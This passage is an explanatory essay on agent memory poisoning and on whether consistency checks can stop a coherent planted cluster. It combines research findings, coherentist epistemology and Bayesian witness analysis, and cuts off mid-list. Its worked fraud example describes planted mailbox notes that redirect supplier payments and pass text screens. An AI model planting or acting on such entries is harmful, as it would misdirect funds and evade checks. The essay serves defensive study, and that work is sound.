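# Can consistency checking protect an agent's memory from coherent poisoning?

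## How an agent's memory works and what a consistency check can see

An AI agent is a language model that can write text and take actions, such as reading email, querying a database or making a payment. The model itself retains nothing between sessions, so developers give it an agent memory, which is a store of entries that the agent writes in one session and retrieves in later ones. Each entry is a single item, such as a claim, a note or a record of a past action. Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful entries into that store so that they steer the agent later.

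A consistency check might protect an agent's memory by accepting or rejecting each entry based on whether it contradicts other entries. An adversary can respond with a planted cluster, a set of false entries that agree with and support one another. How well the check works against a planted cluster depends on how entries get into the memory and what the check compares.

### Writing, retrieving and acting

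Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, describes the memory as a loop and writes it as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent receives an input x, such as a user's message or the output of a tool. The function R retrieves the entries in the memory M that are relevant to x. The model π then chooses an action a based on those entries and its current goals g. Finally, the function U builds the next version of the memory from the old one, the input, the action, and any feedback o or reward r.

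In a well-designed system, according to Du, U appends, summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. AWS's documentation for its AgentCore Memory service describes a commercial version, in which a background process extracts insights from the raw conversation and then consolidates them with what the memory already holds.

Users seldom dictate what goes into an agent's memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) list four routes by which agents write to long-term memory in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. Sometimes a text contains an explicit instruction to remember something. More often the model selects what to store, because it has standing instructions to save whatever looks relevant, because a long session needs summarizing, or because a finished task looks worth keeping as a reusable procedure. Emails, web pages and tool outputs all pass through the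 same working text as the user's own words, so content from any of them can be stored in memory.

This is why a false entry outlasts the session that created it. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page needs the model to read that page every time, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write, as Dash and colleagues point out, because agents later retrieve stored entries without verifying where they came from. By the time an entry is retrieved, the email behind it may be weeks old and no longer open. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) also identifies persistence as the problem, since the system goes on trusting what it once stored. Because each action feeds into the next version of the memory, one bad write can affect many later steps.

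### What the adversary can and cannot do

Dash and colleagues assume an outside adversary who can place content in the web pages, documents, emails and tool outputs that the agent handles in its normal work. This adversary cannot read or directly modify the memory, change the agent's standing instructions, pose as the user or watch the model's reasoning. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, assumes much the same, and adds that the adversary knows what questions the agent is likely to face. If the agent pays suppliers, this takes no inside knowledge, because someone will eventually ask it where to send a payment.

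Researchers define the adversary slightly differently. In some experiments, the adversary is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory many people share, a case that Dash and colleagues exclude. The definitions all assume that the adversary can add entries through ordinary, untrusted channels but cannot edit the rest of the memory or read all of it.

### The supplier's account

Take an office agent that pays invoices. Its memory holds five notes about one supplier.

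| Note | Where it came from | Content |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | An invoice | The supplier's account ends in 41. |
| H2 | The payment log | The last payment went to the account ending in 41. |
| P1 | A mailbox | The supplier has changed banks; its account now ends in 77. |
| P2 | The same mailbox | The next invoice is payable to the account ending in 77. |
| P3 | The same mailbox | The supplier has closed its old account and uses the one ending in 77. |

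H1 and H2 are honest. The payment log adds information to the invoice only if it is more than a copy of the number printed there. Suppose the payment arrived and the supplier never complained of missing money, so the log does add information.

P1, P2 and P3 are the planted cluster. Each looks like routine business correspondence, with no instruction to the model and no strange wording. They also fit together, since the closed account explains the new number and the new number explains the line about the next invoice. If the supplier really had changed banks, its honest emails could read exactly the same.

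That last point limits any defence that examines only the text. Karunanidhi wrote three plainly worded entries for each of 120 false facts and ran them through software that screens every entry before storage, which rejected none of the 360. His explanation is that telling a false assertion from a true one generally requires information from outside the text, and the supplier example supports this.

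The fraud is much older than AI agents, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts the losses for 2025 at $3 billion. According to FBI IC3's page *Business Email Compromise (BEC)*, criminals frequently carry it out by taking over a legitimate business email account. So the mailbox behind P1 to P3 may well be the supplier's real one, in which case a check of the sender's address would find nothing wrong.

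### Contradiction, support and independence

"Checking a claim against the rest of the memory" can mean any of three tests, and the results for the five notes depend on which test is used.

The simplest consistency check looks for contradictions. If the five notes are read as claims about the account today, six of their ten pairs conflict, because each H note contradicts each P note. The check can detect that something is wrong but not which side is wrong, because contradiction is symmetric. Choosing between the H and P notes requires another rule.

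The notes may not conflict at all. The account may have ended in 41 in March and in 77 in April, in which case all five notes are true. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a newer state that replaces an older one, a correction of something that was always wrong, and two statements that hold in different contexts. It warns against always letting the newest entry win. Yet preferring the newest record is common advice. Du recommends it for stale entries, alongside source attribution and flagging contradictions, and at least one benchmark uses it for scoring. According to *MindMemOS* (2026), MemoryAgentBench, which tests whether memory systems update themselves, counts the most recently stored fact as the truth even when it is false in the real world. One question asked what Nobuhiro Watsuki, a Japanese manga artist, is famous for. The system archived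 the earlier entry and answered *The Fairly OddParents*, an American cartoon he had nothing to do with, and the benchmark marked the answer correct.

This is a reasonable test of updating, but as a rule for deciding whom to pay it favours the adversary, whose notes arrive last. The damage is worse in systems that overwrite old values with new ones. *MoM* (2026) points out that such a system cannot use its own memory to recover from a wrong entry. Here the update step would erase H1 and H2 when P1 arrived, even though the adversary cannot delete anything itself. By the time P2 and P3 arrived, the memory would already agree with them.

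A check also has to recognise conflicts. Often a later event makes an earlier entry obsolete without any entry directly contradicting it. *STALE* (2026) tested models and memory systems on such implicit conflicts. The model Qwen3.5-27B scored 31.3%, and most memory frameworks scored below 10%.

A stronger test checks for mutual support, which is what philosophers usually mean by coherence. Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2003, revised 2025), gives the example of three claims about a man named John. He was at the scene of a robbery, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. None of these follows logically from the other two, but each is more probable if the others are true, which is how C. I. Lewis defined coherence. Absence of contradiction is a much weaker requirement.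 "The supplier's account ends in 41" and "the office closes at six" are consistent but don't support each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* also treats logical consistency as only one ingredient of coherence, alongside explanatory and inductive relations among beliefs.

By this standard the planted notes do well, probably better than the honest ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Laurence BonJour holds that coherence grows with the number and strength of the inferential links between beliefs, and shrinks when the system splits into unconnected parts or contains anomalies it cannot explain. Someone inventing a story can write such links into it. P3 even explains the honest notes, because an account that the supplier has since closed would still appear on an old invoice and in an old payment record. Anyone who keeps to 41 must explain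 where three notes about 77 came from, and nothing in the memory indicates that the explanation is fraud.

The remaining test concerns where the notes came from. Agreement counts as corroboration only if the sources are independent, meaning that their errors have no common cause and one compromise does not corrupt both. Two people who each saw a traffic accident are independent witnesses; if one of them merely heard about it from the other, there is really one witness. Olsson's entry gives a standard formal version. Let A be the claim that the account ends in 77, and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports of A. The reports are independent, given the facts, if

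P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A).

In words, learning of one report does not change the probability of the other once the truth about the account is fixed. The planted notes violate the second equation badly. If the account does not end in 77, a stray note giving exactly those two digits is very unlikely. But once P1 exists, P2 is close to certain, since the same person wrote both. Three notes from one mailbox therefore provide little more evidence than one.

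Unlike the tests for contradiction and support, this one needs information that the text of a note does not contain. The system must record which channel each note arrived through (an origin label) when it writes the note, and Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no robust way of tracking this. Without origin labels, the check can use only the text of the five notes, where 77 leads by three to two.

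### When the memory is silent

Without H1 and H2, the memory holds nothing about the supplier's account. This can happen when the supplier is new or the office has never stored its bank details. P1 then contradicts nothing, so a check designed to accept every uncontradicted entry will accept it. Once P1 is stored, the memory supports P2 and P3.

The designer could require positive support for every entry before accepting it. P1 would then have to wait, but so would the first true note about every new supplier, and an agent that could learn only what it already partly knew would not be very useful. If the check counts waiting entries as support for one another, P1 would not wait long, because P2 would soon arrive and support it.

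Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, measured how much a memory's existing entries affect an attack's success. Their agent answered questions about hospital patients, and the planted entries were meant to make it look up the wrong patient. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent gives the answer or takes the action the attacker wanted. When the memory started empty, this rate was 62% with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the memory already held a handful of legitimate entries, some of them about the patient in question, the rates dropped to about 7% and zero, respectively.

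These experiments were small, using one pair of patients and two modest models. No consistency check was running, so the honest entries helped in simpler ways. With GPT-4o-mini, they mostly displaced the planted entries from the few that the agent retrieved. With the Llama model, the agent still retrieved the planted entries almost every time, but it followed the pattern of the honest ones.

Honest entries do not always win that competition. Karunanidhi's test memory contained genuine evidence for the questions, and his planted entries made up only 1.2% of it, but the agent's accuracy still fell from 85% to 30%. He had worded the false entries like the questions, and without a retrieval defence, one of them ranked first for every question. Retrieval can therefore also keep a check from flagging a false entry. If the check compares P1 only with the entries retrieved alongside it, and retrieval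 misses H1 and H2, it cannot detect that they conflict with P1.

### Four guarantees

An integrity guarantee is a statement that, under specified assumptions, planted entries cannot cause a specified kind of harm. "The memory is safe" is too vague to qualify. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) groups defences under prevention, containment and recovery. Adding the case in which false entries enter the memory but do not determine the answer gives four guarantees that the office might want.

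The most ambitious form of protection is exclusion, which means keeping false entries out of the memory. The write step would have to reject P1, P2 and P3 but accept the same words from a supplier who really had changed banks.

Outvoting is a weaker requirement. Planted notes may enter memory, but honest entries must outweigh them whenever the agent answers, so that the answer stays 41. The result depends on whether each note or each origin gets one vote. Counting notes gives 77, as above. Counting origins gives 41, because the invoice and the payment log outvote the mailbox two to one, as long as the adversary controls only that mailbox. Outvoting can't work if the memory holds no honest entries on the question.

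Containment applies to actions. The memory may hold false notes, and the agent may even answer "77" when a colleague asks, but planted entries cannot cause a serious action such as a payment. FBI IC3 takes this approach when it tells companies to use a secondary channel to verify any request to change account information. Calling the supplier protects the money even when the memory has nothing to check the request against, as long as the phone number did not come from the same mailbox as the request. The call does not correct the wrong answer the colleague received.

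The last is full removal. Once someone discovers that P1 to P3 are false, the office can delete them and everything that came from them. Deleting the three notes is easy, but Lin and colleagues describe how a single entry can leave derivatives in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, stored lessons and memories shared with other agents. Suppose the agent has already paid one invoice to the account ending in 77. The payment log now accurately records that payment, and the agent may have stored the record as a note of the same form as H2. Deleting P1 to P3 leaves that note in place, with the payment log as its origin. Lin and colleagues cite a study of agents that distil new skills from old ones, in which removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it.

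## Philosophical argument: why a coherent set of beliefs can be false

An agent that accepts a note because it agrees with the rest of its memory is following a rule that philosophers have long debated. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified, meaning that someone has good reason to hold it, when it fits with their other beliefs, and that no belief is a privileged starting point. If coherentists were right, and justified beliefs were usually true, a consistency check would need only the agent's memory.

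### Where reasons come to an end

Coherentism is one answer to an old puzzle about what justifies a belief. Suppose an agent believes that the supplier's account ends in 41 because the invoice shows that number, and trusts the invoice because the last payment went to the same account and nobody complained. Each reason needs a further reason, so the chain must go on for ever, circle back on itself or stop somewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this argument to Aristotle, who took it to support foundationalism, the view that the chain stops at basic beliefs, which need no support from other beliefs. Descartes wanted his foundations to be self-evident, but many later foundationalists let a perception count as basic even though it may turn out to be wrong.

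Coherentists don't think of justification as a chain of beliefs. They agree that arguing from A to B to C and back to A persuades nobody. But in his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, Laurence BonJour proposed that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, if it is coherent enough, and that single beliefs are justified by being part of that system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a trial in which several agreeing testimonies lead to a verdict, though none of them would be enough alone. Few epistemologists are coherentists today, and BonJour had given up the view by 1999.

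Two claims are mixed together here, and an agent's designer can adopt one without the other. The first is that a belief must cohere with others to be justified, which gives a rule for rejecting memory entries. The second is that coherence is enough to justify a belief, which gives a rule for accepting them. The objections below apply to the rule for accepting entries.

The rule for rejecting is hard to apply in practice. Christopher Cherniak considered someone testing 138 beliefs for consistency with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this would take more than twenty billion years, even if each line took only the time light needs to cross a proton. Comparing entries two at a time takes far fewer checks, since 138 entries make only 9,453 pairs, but it can miss conflicts among three or more entries. For example,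 "The supplier has only one account", "its account for invoices ends in 41" and "its account for refunds ends in 77" cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

### Many stories, equally coherent

According to the alternative-systems objection, every coherent set of beliefs is incompatible with other sets that are just as coherent. If coherence were enough for justification, each of these sets would be justified for anyone who believed it. At most one of them can be entirely true, so coherence is a poor guide to which one is true.

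The supplier's notes are a small example of this. In one story, the supplier still uses its old bank, and the invoice and the payment log agree. In the other, it has moved to a new bank and closed the old account, and three notes agree. Both stories are internally consistent.

Paul Thagard, a philosopher who treats coherence as a computational problem, offers a way to state the tie exactly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his scheme places a positive constraint between two claims that fit together, and a reasoner satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both. Two claims that conflict have a negative constraint between them, which the reasoner satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. The aim is to accept and reject claims in the way that satisfies the most constraints.

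If we read the five notes as claims about the account today, H1 agrees with H2 and the P notes agree in three pairs, which gives four positive constraints. The six conflicting pairs give six negative ones. Accepting the H notes and rejecting the P notes satisfies all ten constraints, and so does the reverse. For any set of notes, swapping "accepted" and "rejected" throughout never changes whether a constraint is satisfied.

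Thagard breaks such ties with a further principle, that reports of observations have some acceptability of their own. Suppose each accepted observation earns one extra point. If all five notes count as observations, 77 wins three points to two. If only the payment log counts, 41 wins one to zero. The designer has to decide which notes are observations, and can't do so by checking whether the notes are coherent.

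Measuring coherence by the number of links between beliefs, as one of BonJour's criteria does, makes things worse. A cluster of n notes has n(n − 1)/2 links if every pair is linked, so the H notes have one link, the P notes have three, and a planted cluster of ten has 45. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions dividing the number of links by the number of beliefs as a possible correction, but the result, (n − 1)/2, still rises with every note the adversary adds.

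This argument establishes only that a coherent rival story can exist, not that anyone will write it or that the agent will act on it. In an office that nobody attacks, notes may agree mostly because they are true, and a consistency check could work well for years. Under attack, results vary widely. The patient-records attack that Sunil and colleagues ran succeeded far more often when the memory started empty than when it already held a few legitimate entries. Coherent false stories were possible in both settings, so philosophical argument could not have predicted the difference, and only experiments can establish how often a planted cluster succeeds.

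### Coherence without contact

The isolation objection would stand even if no coherent system had a rival. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system can be highly coherent when nothing in the outside world has shaped it. We would then have little reason to expect it to describe the world correctly.

Deleting H1 and H2 shows the difference. The three P notes then have no competitor in the memory, and they support one another as well as before. They still carry no information about where the supplier banks, because their writer chose the number 77 for his own purposes and would have written the same three notes wherever the supplier banked.

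H2 is better supported because the way it entered the memory connects it to the world. The payment software wrote it after money had moved, and the supplier never complained of missing money. The text of H2 does not show this. Anyone could type a note with the same wording, and it would cohere with the other notes equally well.

The two objections therefore need different fixes. A rule such as "prefer the older story" would break the tie between 41 and 77, but it would not help a memory whose only story came from the adversary. That memory needs input from another source.

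### Lewis and Russell on trusting memory

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis worked out the best-known argument that coherence can make memories trustworthy in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). He argued that whatever a person seems to remember is credible to some degree simply because the person seems to remember it. When many such recollections are congruent, Lewis's word for coherent, each becomes more credible than it was alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* explains, he insisted that congruence adds nothing unless at least some of the recollections already have credibility that does not come from the others.

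Lewis illustrated the second step with unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A false witness has a vast number of stories to choose from, so two false witnesses would hardly ever choose the same one. He compared the chance to that of repeatedly drawing the one white marble from a very large lot. He argued that such agreement would be a remarkable coincidence unless the witnesses were telling the truth. This argument requires the witnesses to be independent. One person wrote P1, P2 and P3, so it is not surprising that they agree on 77.

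Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, essentially agreed with Lewis that coherence has no effect on items with no credibility of their own. They were less satisfied with his claim that coherence raises probability far enough for practical reliance. They concluded that such a strong connection depends on the Principle of Indifference, which treats possibilities as equally probable when there is no reason to favour any of them. The marbles argument relies on this principle when it treats every false story as equally likely to come up. This is awkward for Lewis, who rejected the principle in the same book, and worse for an office facing fraud, where false stories are far from equally likely because a thief will name an account that he controls.

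Bertrand Russell described the extreme case in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He pointed out that it is logically possible that the world began five minutes ago, complete with people who "remember" a past that never happened. Remembering takes place in the present, and its content could be the same whether or not the past was real. These false memories could all agree with one another perfectly. Russell called such hypotheses logically tenable but uninteresting, and used this one only to analyse what memory is.

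Lewis answered doubts of this kind by saying that they have no meaningful content, because no experience could ever count for or against the sceptic's alternative. Even if that answer works for human memory, it does not carry over to an agent's. An engineer can load a new agent with entries about a year in which it never ran, which is Russell's story on a small scale. Planting a cluster of entries also leaves evidence, so a phone call to the supplier can count for or against the suspicion that it happened.

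Lewis's first step also applies poorly to agents. A human recollection usually comes from the person's own experience, but much of an agent's memory comes from text that somebody else wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* quotes the philosopher Jackson, who summarizes one view of memory as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that what comes out is no better supported than what went in.

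The same entry describes a dispute about forgotten doubts. Suppose someone has a reason to doubt a belief, then forgets the reason and keeps the belief. Many philosophers deny that forgetting could make the belief better justified, but others think it can. McGrath holds that such beliefs are "innocent until proven guilty", and Lackey argues that people who know they are generally careful about what they believe have some support for a belief whose origin they have forgotten. An agent can lose a doubt in the same way, by condensing "an unexpected email gives a new account ending in 77" to "the account ends in 77". Lackey's defence would then require the agent to have been careful about what it stored, and an agent that saves whatever looks relevant in its email has not been.

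Another approach is to test a memory by what it predicts. In *The Reliability of Memory*, Hasan argues that when people have the experiences their apparent memories lead them to expect, the best explanation is that those memories are reliable. He builds on a 1942 proposal by R. F. Harrod. Robert Coburn objected to that proposal in 1960, arguing that some false memories predict the same experience as true ones. For example, someone who seems to remember hearing a sound for several minutes expects it to continue, and it does. But it would also continue if the memory were false and the sound, which had been coming and going at ten-minute intervals for hours, had just started again. Hasan believes his version avoids this objection.

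For the supplier's notes, the objection means that the agent should choose carefully which predictions to test. An agent that believes P2 expects an invoice payable to 77, but the adversary can send one. A trial payment of one cent to 77 would arrive whether the account belonged to the supplier or the thief. Sending one cent to 41 is a better test, at least of P3, because a bank would normally return money sent to a closed account.

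Hasan's main difficulty is avoiding circularity, since anyone following a long argument for trusting memory has to rely on memory to keep track of its steps. BonJour (2010) thought this left us, in a way, with scepticism. An office is in a better position with its agent, because the bank and the telephone are outside the agent's memory and a colleague can use them without trusting any entry in it.

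### BonJour's observation requirement

In 1985 BonJour was still defending coherentism, and he tried to account for input from the world without giving any belief a privileged status. He began with what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs. For example, a person who sees a red book on a desk does not infer that the book is there and cannot choose whether to believe it. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* quotes BonJour's description of the results of observation as "caused from outside the system of beliefs but justified only from within". Such a belief is justified by two further beliefs, that it arose spontaneously and that spontaneous beliefs of its kind tend to be true.

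According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, BonJour's Observation Requirement is roughly that any system containing justified beliefs about the world must include the belief that a reasonable variety of its spontaneous beliefs are likely to be true. A false picture of the world should repeatedly conflict with new observations. So if a system keeps accepting observations it cannot choose and still stays coherent for a long time, BonJour thought the best explanation was that it is roughly correct.

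An agent's incoming mail is spontaneous in much this sense, because the agent neither infers the messages nor chooses what they contain. BonJour's two-part justification for P1 would be that the message arrived without any inference by the agent, and that messages from this mailbox about this supplier have tended to be true, perhaps for years. If criminals took over the supplier's real mailbox last week, both statements are still correct, and together they support 77.

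Whether the requirement helps depends on whether the adversary controls the rest of the agent's input. Suppose the office pays the account ending in 77, and a month later the supplier's bookkeeper calls to ask where the money is. The adversary cannot stop her from calling, and her complaint conflicts with the story of the new bank. The agent, or the people running it, would then have good reason to drop the P notes. But if everything the agent learns about the supplier comes through the captured mailbox, the adversary can send a receipt thanking the office for its payment. The agent then keeps paying the thief every month, even though it still accepts observations and its memory stays coherent, as BonJour required.

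Even honest input may come too late. The bookkeeper calls because the money has gone, so coherence over time can help the office discover the fraud and stop the next payment, but it cannot protect the first.

Susan Haack, a British philosopher, raised a deeper objection in *Coherentism Discomposed* (1992), arguing that BonJour's requirement is ambiguous. It may mean only that the system must contain beliefs about which of its beliefs come from experience. This reading is compatible with coherentism, but it does not guarantee any input from experience, because those beliefs can be false. Or it may mean that some beliefs must actually come from experience. This second reading guarantees input, but justification then no longer depends only on how beliefs fit together.

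Agent memory has a close counterpart to each reading. An entry such as "bank details from this mailbox are checked and reliable" is one more claim that the adversary can plant along with P1 to P3. An origin label, by contrast, records how an entry arrived, and the text of an email cannot change it if the software is sound. BonJour later accepted much of the criticism. He conceded that if the only evidence that a system receives observations is its own belief that it does, countless rival systems can contain the same belief, and the alternative-systems objection returns.

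### Coherence as a supplement

Most philosophers who tried to answer the two objections ended up giving some beliefs a special status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes many of the resulting theories as weak foundationalism. On this view, coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have a little justification from another source, such as observation, but it cannot create justification from nothing. Lewis held this view, and Thagard in effect holds it too, through his principle about observations. BonJour disagreed with Lewis in 1985, claiming that agreement among independent witnesses counts even if no witness has any credibility individually. Later theorems in probability theory support Lewis's position under the usual definitions.

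For the five notes, this means deciding how credible each source is before counting any agreement among them. The payment log has some credibility because the payments were actually made. The mailbox may have some too, since the supplier has used it honestly for years and a weak foundationalist has no reason to dismiss it entirely. But P2 and P3 add little to that credibility, since they come from the same mailbox as P1.

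Haack's own theory, foundherentism, which she presented in *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993), holds that justification depends on both experience and mutual support among beliefs. She compares it to a crossword puzzle, in which the clues stand for a person's experience and the answers already filled in stand for the person's other beliefs. A solver judges a new answer by its clue and by the letters it shares with crossing answers. Answers can support one another without vicious circularity because each also has its own clue.

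A solver who ignored the clues could fill part of the crossword grid with wrong words that cross perfectly. The planted notes fit together in the same way, and the remedy is to check them against the clues. In the supplier's case, that means checking the bank's records or calling a number the office already had. Haack's analogy assumes that the clues stay fixed while the solver works. An agent can't assume this about its mailbox, so its designer has to find out who can write to each channel before the agent relies on that channel for clues.

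## Probability theory: when agreement is evidence

A designer who knows how each channel behaves can use probability theory to calculate how much an agreeing entry should count. The calculation treats every entry as a report from a source, whether a person, a mailbox or the payment software. Several weak reports can add up to strong evidence, but they are much weaker evidence if one author may have written them all.

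### Entries as witness reports

Let A be the claim that the supplier's account ends in 77, and let E be the arrival of a note that reports A. The strength of the note as evidence depends on P(E | A), the chance of receiving it if A is true, and P(E | not-A), the chance of receiving it if A is false. Dividing the former by the latter gives the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence,

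odds of A after the note = odds of A before the note × likelihood ratio

where the odds of A are P(A) / P(not-A). A note is individually credible if it raises the probability of A by itself, which happens exactly when its likelihood ratio is above 1.

Multiplying the ratios of several notes requires the notes to be conditionally independent, meaning independent given the facts. Such notes can still be correlated. Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that hearing one honest witness should make us expect the next to agree, because both are responding to the same facts. A correlation between two notes therefore does not prove collusion.

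Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), describe two ways witnesses can fail to be independent. In their murder story, one source reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports lose their force as evidence against the butler if the sources agreed on the story beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them guessed the rest. An agent can produce the second kind of dependence without any adversary. If it reads P1 and writes itself a reminder to pay the next invoice to 77, the reminder agrees with P1 but is not independent evidence.

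### When each report is worthless alone

Suppose that two reports are conditionally independent and that neither is individually credible. Each is then just as likely to arrive whether A is true or false:

P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁ | not-A) and P(E₂ | A) = P(E₂ | not-A)

Conditional independence allows us to multiply:

P(E₁, E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | not-A) × P(E₂ | not-A) = P(E₁, E₂ | not-A)

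The likelihood ratio of the pair is 1, so the probability of A doesn't change. A hundred such reports wouldn't change it either, because the product of their likelihood ratios would still be 1.

The philosopher Michael Huemer published this argument against BonJour in 1997. Olsson extended it to reports with different contents, which matters here because P1 and P3 differ slightly. The result supports Lewis against BonJour. If each report has some credibility and the reports are conditionally independent, their agreement supports A more strongly than either report does alone.

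### Three notes about 77

Suppose that after seeing the invoice and the payment log, the office thinks there is a 1% chance that the account now ends in 77. Each new note lists 77 with probability 0.8 if that is true and 0.1 if it is false, so a note listing 77 has a likelihood ratio of 8. One such note raises the probability to 7.5%, and two independent ones raise it to 39%. Three independent notes have a combined ratio of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 512 to 99, or a probability of about 84%.

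Now allow a 5% chance that a single author wrote all the notes and would say 77 whether or not it was true. For n agreeing notes the likelihood ratio becomes

[0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8ⁿ] / [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ]

| Agreeing notes | Probability of 77 if the notes are certainly independent | Likelihood ratio with a 5% chance of one author | Probability of 77 with that chance | Probability that one author wrote them all |
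|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 5.6 | 5.3% | 33% |
| 2 | 39% | 11.1 | 10.0% | 76% |
| 3 | 84% | 10.5 | 9.6% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 7.2 | 6.8% | 94% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 3.0 | 3.0% | 98% |

With three notes, a 5% doubt about authorship cuts the ratio from 512 to about 10.5 and the probability from 84% to about 10%. The ratio peaks at two notes and then falls towards 1, where the notes would provide no evidence.

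The probability that 77 is true starts to fall with the third agreeing note because, once two notes agree, a third is slightly more likely to agree if 77 is false (86%) than if it is true (82%). If 77 is false, the two agreeing notes almost certainly came from the single author, who will repeat it. They may well have come from honest sources if 77 is true, and honest sources get the number wrong or leave it out a fifth of the time.

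Assuming that honest sources rarely report 77 by mistake does not help much. If the chance of that error were 1% instead of 10%, three independent notes would have a ratio of 512,000. With the 5% doubt, the ratio would be only 10.7, because almost all the remaining risk is that a single author wrote all three notes.

### Too good to be true

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in several settings. Each model contains a rare hidden failure that makes the evidence agree regardless of the truth. As agreeing results accumulate, the failure becomes a better explanation for them.

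Their simplest case is an imaginary Roman pot, dug up in Britain, that was made in either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But one pot in a hundred comes from a workshop whose additive makes the test positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. If every test comes back positive, confidence in a British origin peaks after five tests and then falls back towards its initial 50%.

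In an experiment on police line-ups, witnesses failed to identify the culprit in 48% of the cases where he was present. Gunn and colleagues used this error rate, estimated that witnesses pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time, and assumed that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect in a badly run, biased line-up, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

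Gunn and colleagues also found some sense in an ancient rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if all of them voted guilty. Using modern estimates of jury error, Gunn and colleagues calculated that the probability of guilt falls as the vote approaches unanimity, because a unanimous vote suggests biased proceedings. They warned that their results were unlikely to be exactly right, since real judges talk to one another.

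Their last case involves an adversary. Cryptographic software often has to check that a number is prime, and the Rabin–Miller test does so by repeated trials, each of which rejects a non-prime with probability at least 3/4. After k trials, a non-prime should survive with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. But a stray memory error might change the program so that it accepts every number. If p is the probability of such an error, the chance of accepting a bad number is

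4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p

which never falls below p, however many trials the program runs. For code left in ordinary memory for a month, Gunn and colleagues estimated p at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, more than 2⁸⁰ times the level of risk that designers normally aim for. The remedy is error-correcting memory, which reduces p itself. Further trials would only repeat the test on the same faulty machine.

A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, called Gunn and colleagues' conclusions mostly reasonable but a bit exaggerated. The blogger could not believe that growing agreement among witnesses would make them no better than a random guess, and suspected that the result depended on an independence assumption. The suspicion is partly right, since the line-up model assumes that honest witnesses err independently, which makes a long unanimous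 run very unlikely even when the suspect is guilty. The model also assumes that a bad line-up biases every witness, though Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that real police might run the line-up properly for some of them.

If honest sources always reported a true change of account, the ratio for the supplier's notes would rise from 6.9 for one note to 16.8 for two and 19.6 for three, then level off just below 20, instead of falling after two notes. The limit of 20 holds even without that assumption. A single author who says 77 whether or not the account changed contributes at least 0.05 to the bottom of the fraction, and the top cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.05. With a prior of 1%, no number of notes can then raise the probability of 77 above 17%.

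The model also overstates the evidence for 77, because it assumes that the single author is equally likely to exist whether 77 is true or false. A thief would name an account of his own, so a thief's notes are always false. If the 5% applies only when 77 is false, the ratio is 10 for three notes and about 0.2 for twenty, so twenty agreeing notes would be evidence against 77.

### Why no coherence score is enough

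A memory check would be easier to build if a single score could measure how coherent a set of claims is, and a higher score always meant a higher probability of truth. Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the two most discussed candidates. For two claims A and B, they are

overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

The overlap measure shows how far claims agree, while Tomoji Shogenji's 1999 measure shows how striking their agreement is. If three notes each contain only the claim that the account ends in 77, their overlap is 1, the maximum. If that claim has a prior probability of 1%, their score on Shogenji's measure is 10,000, and a fourth identical note raises it to a million. Neither score depends on whether one person or four people wrote the notes.

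Bovens and Hartmann published the first proof that no such score can work in a 2003 book. A later paper, Bovens and Hartmann's *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (2006), derives the result from a conflict among four assumptions:

- Coherence applies to sets of claims of any size.
- Any two sets can be compared for coherence, and the comparisons form a consistent ranking.
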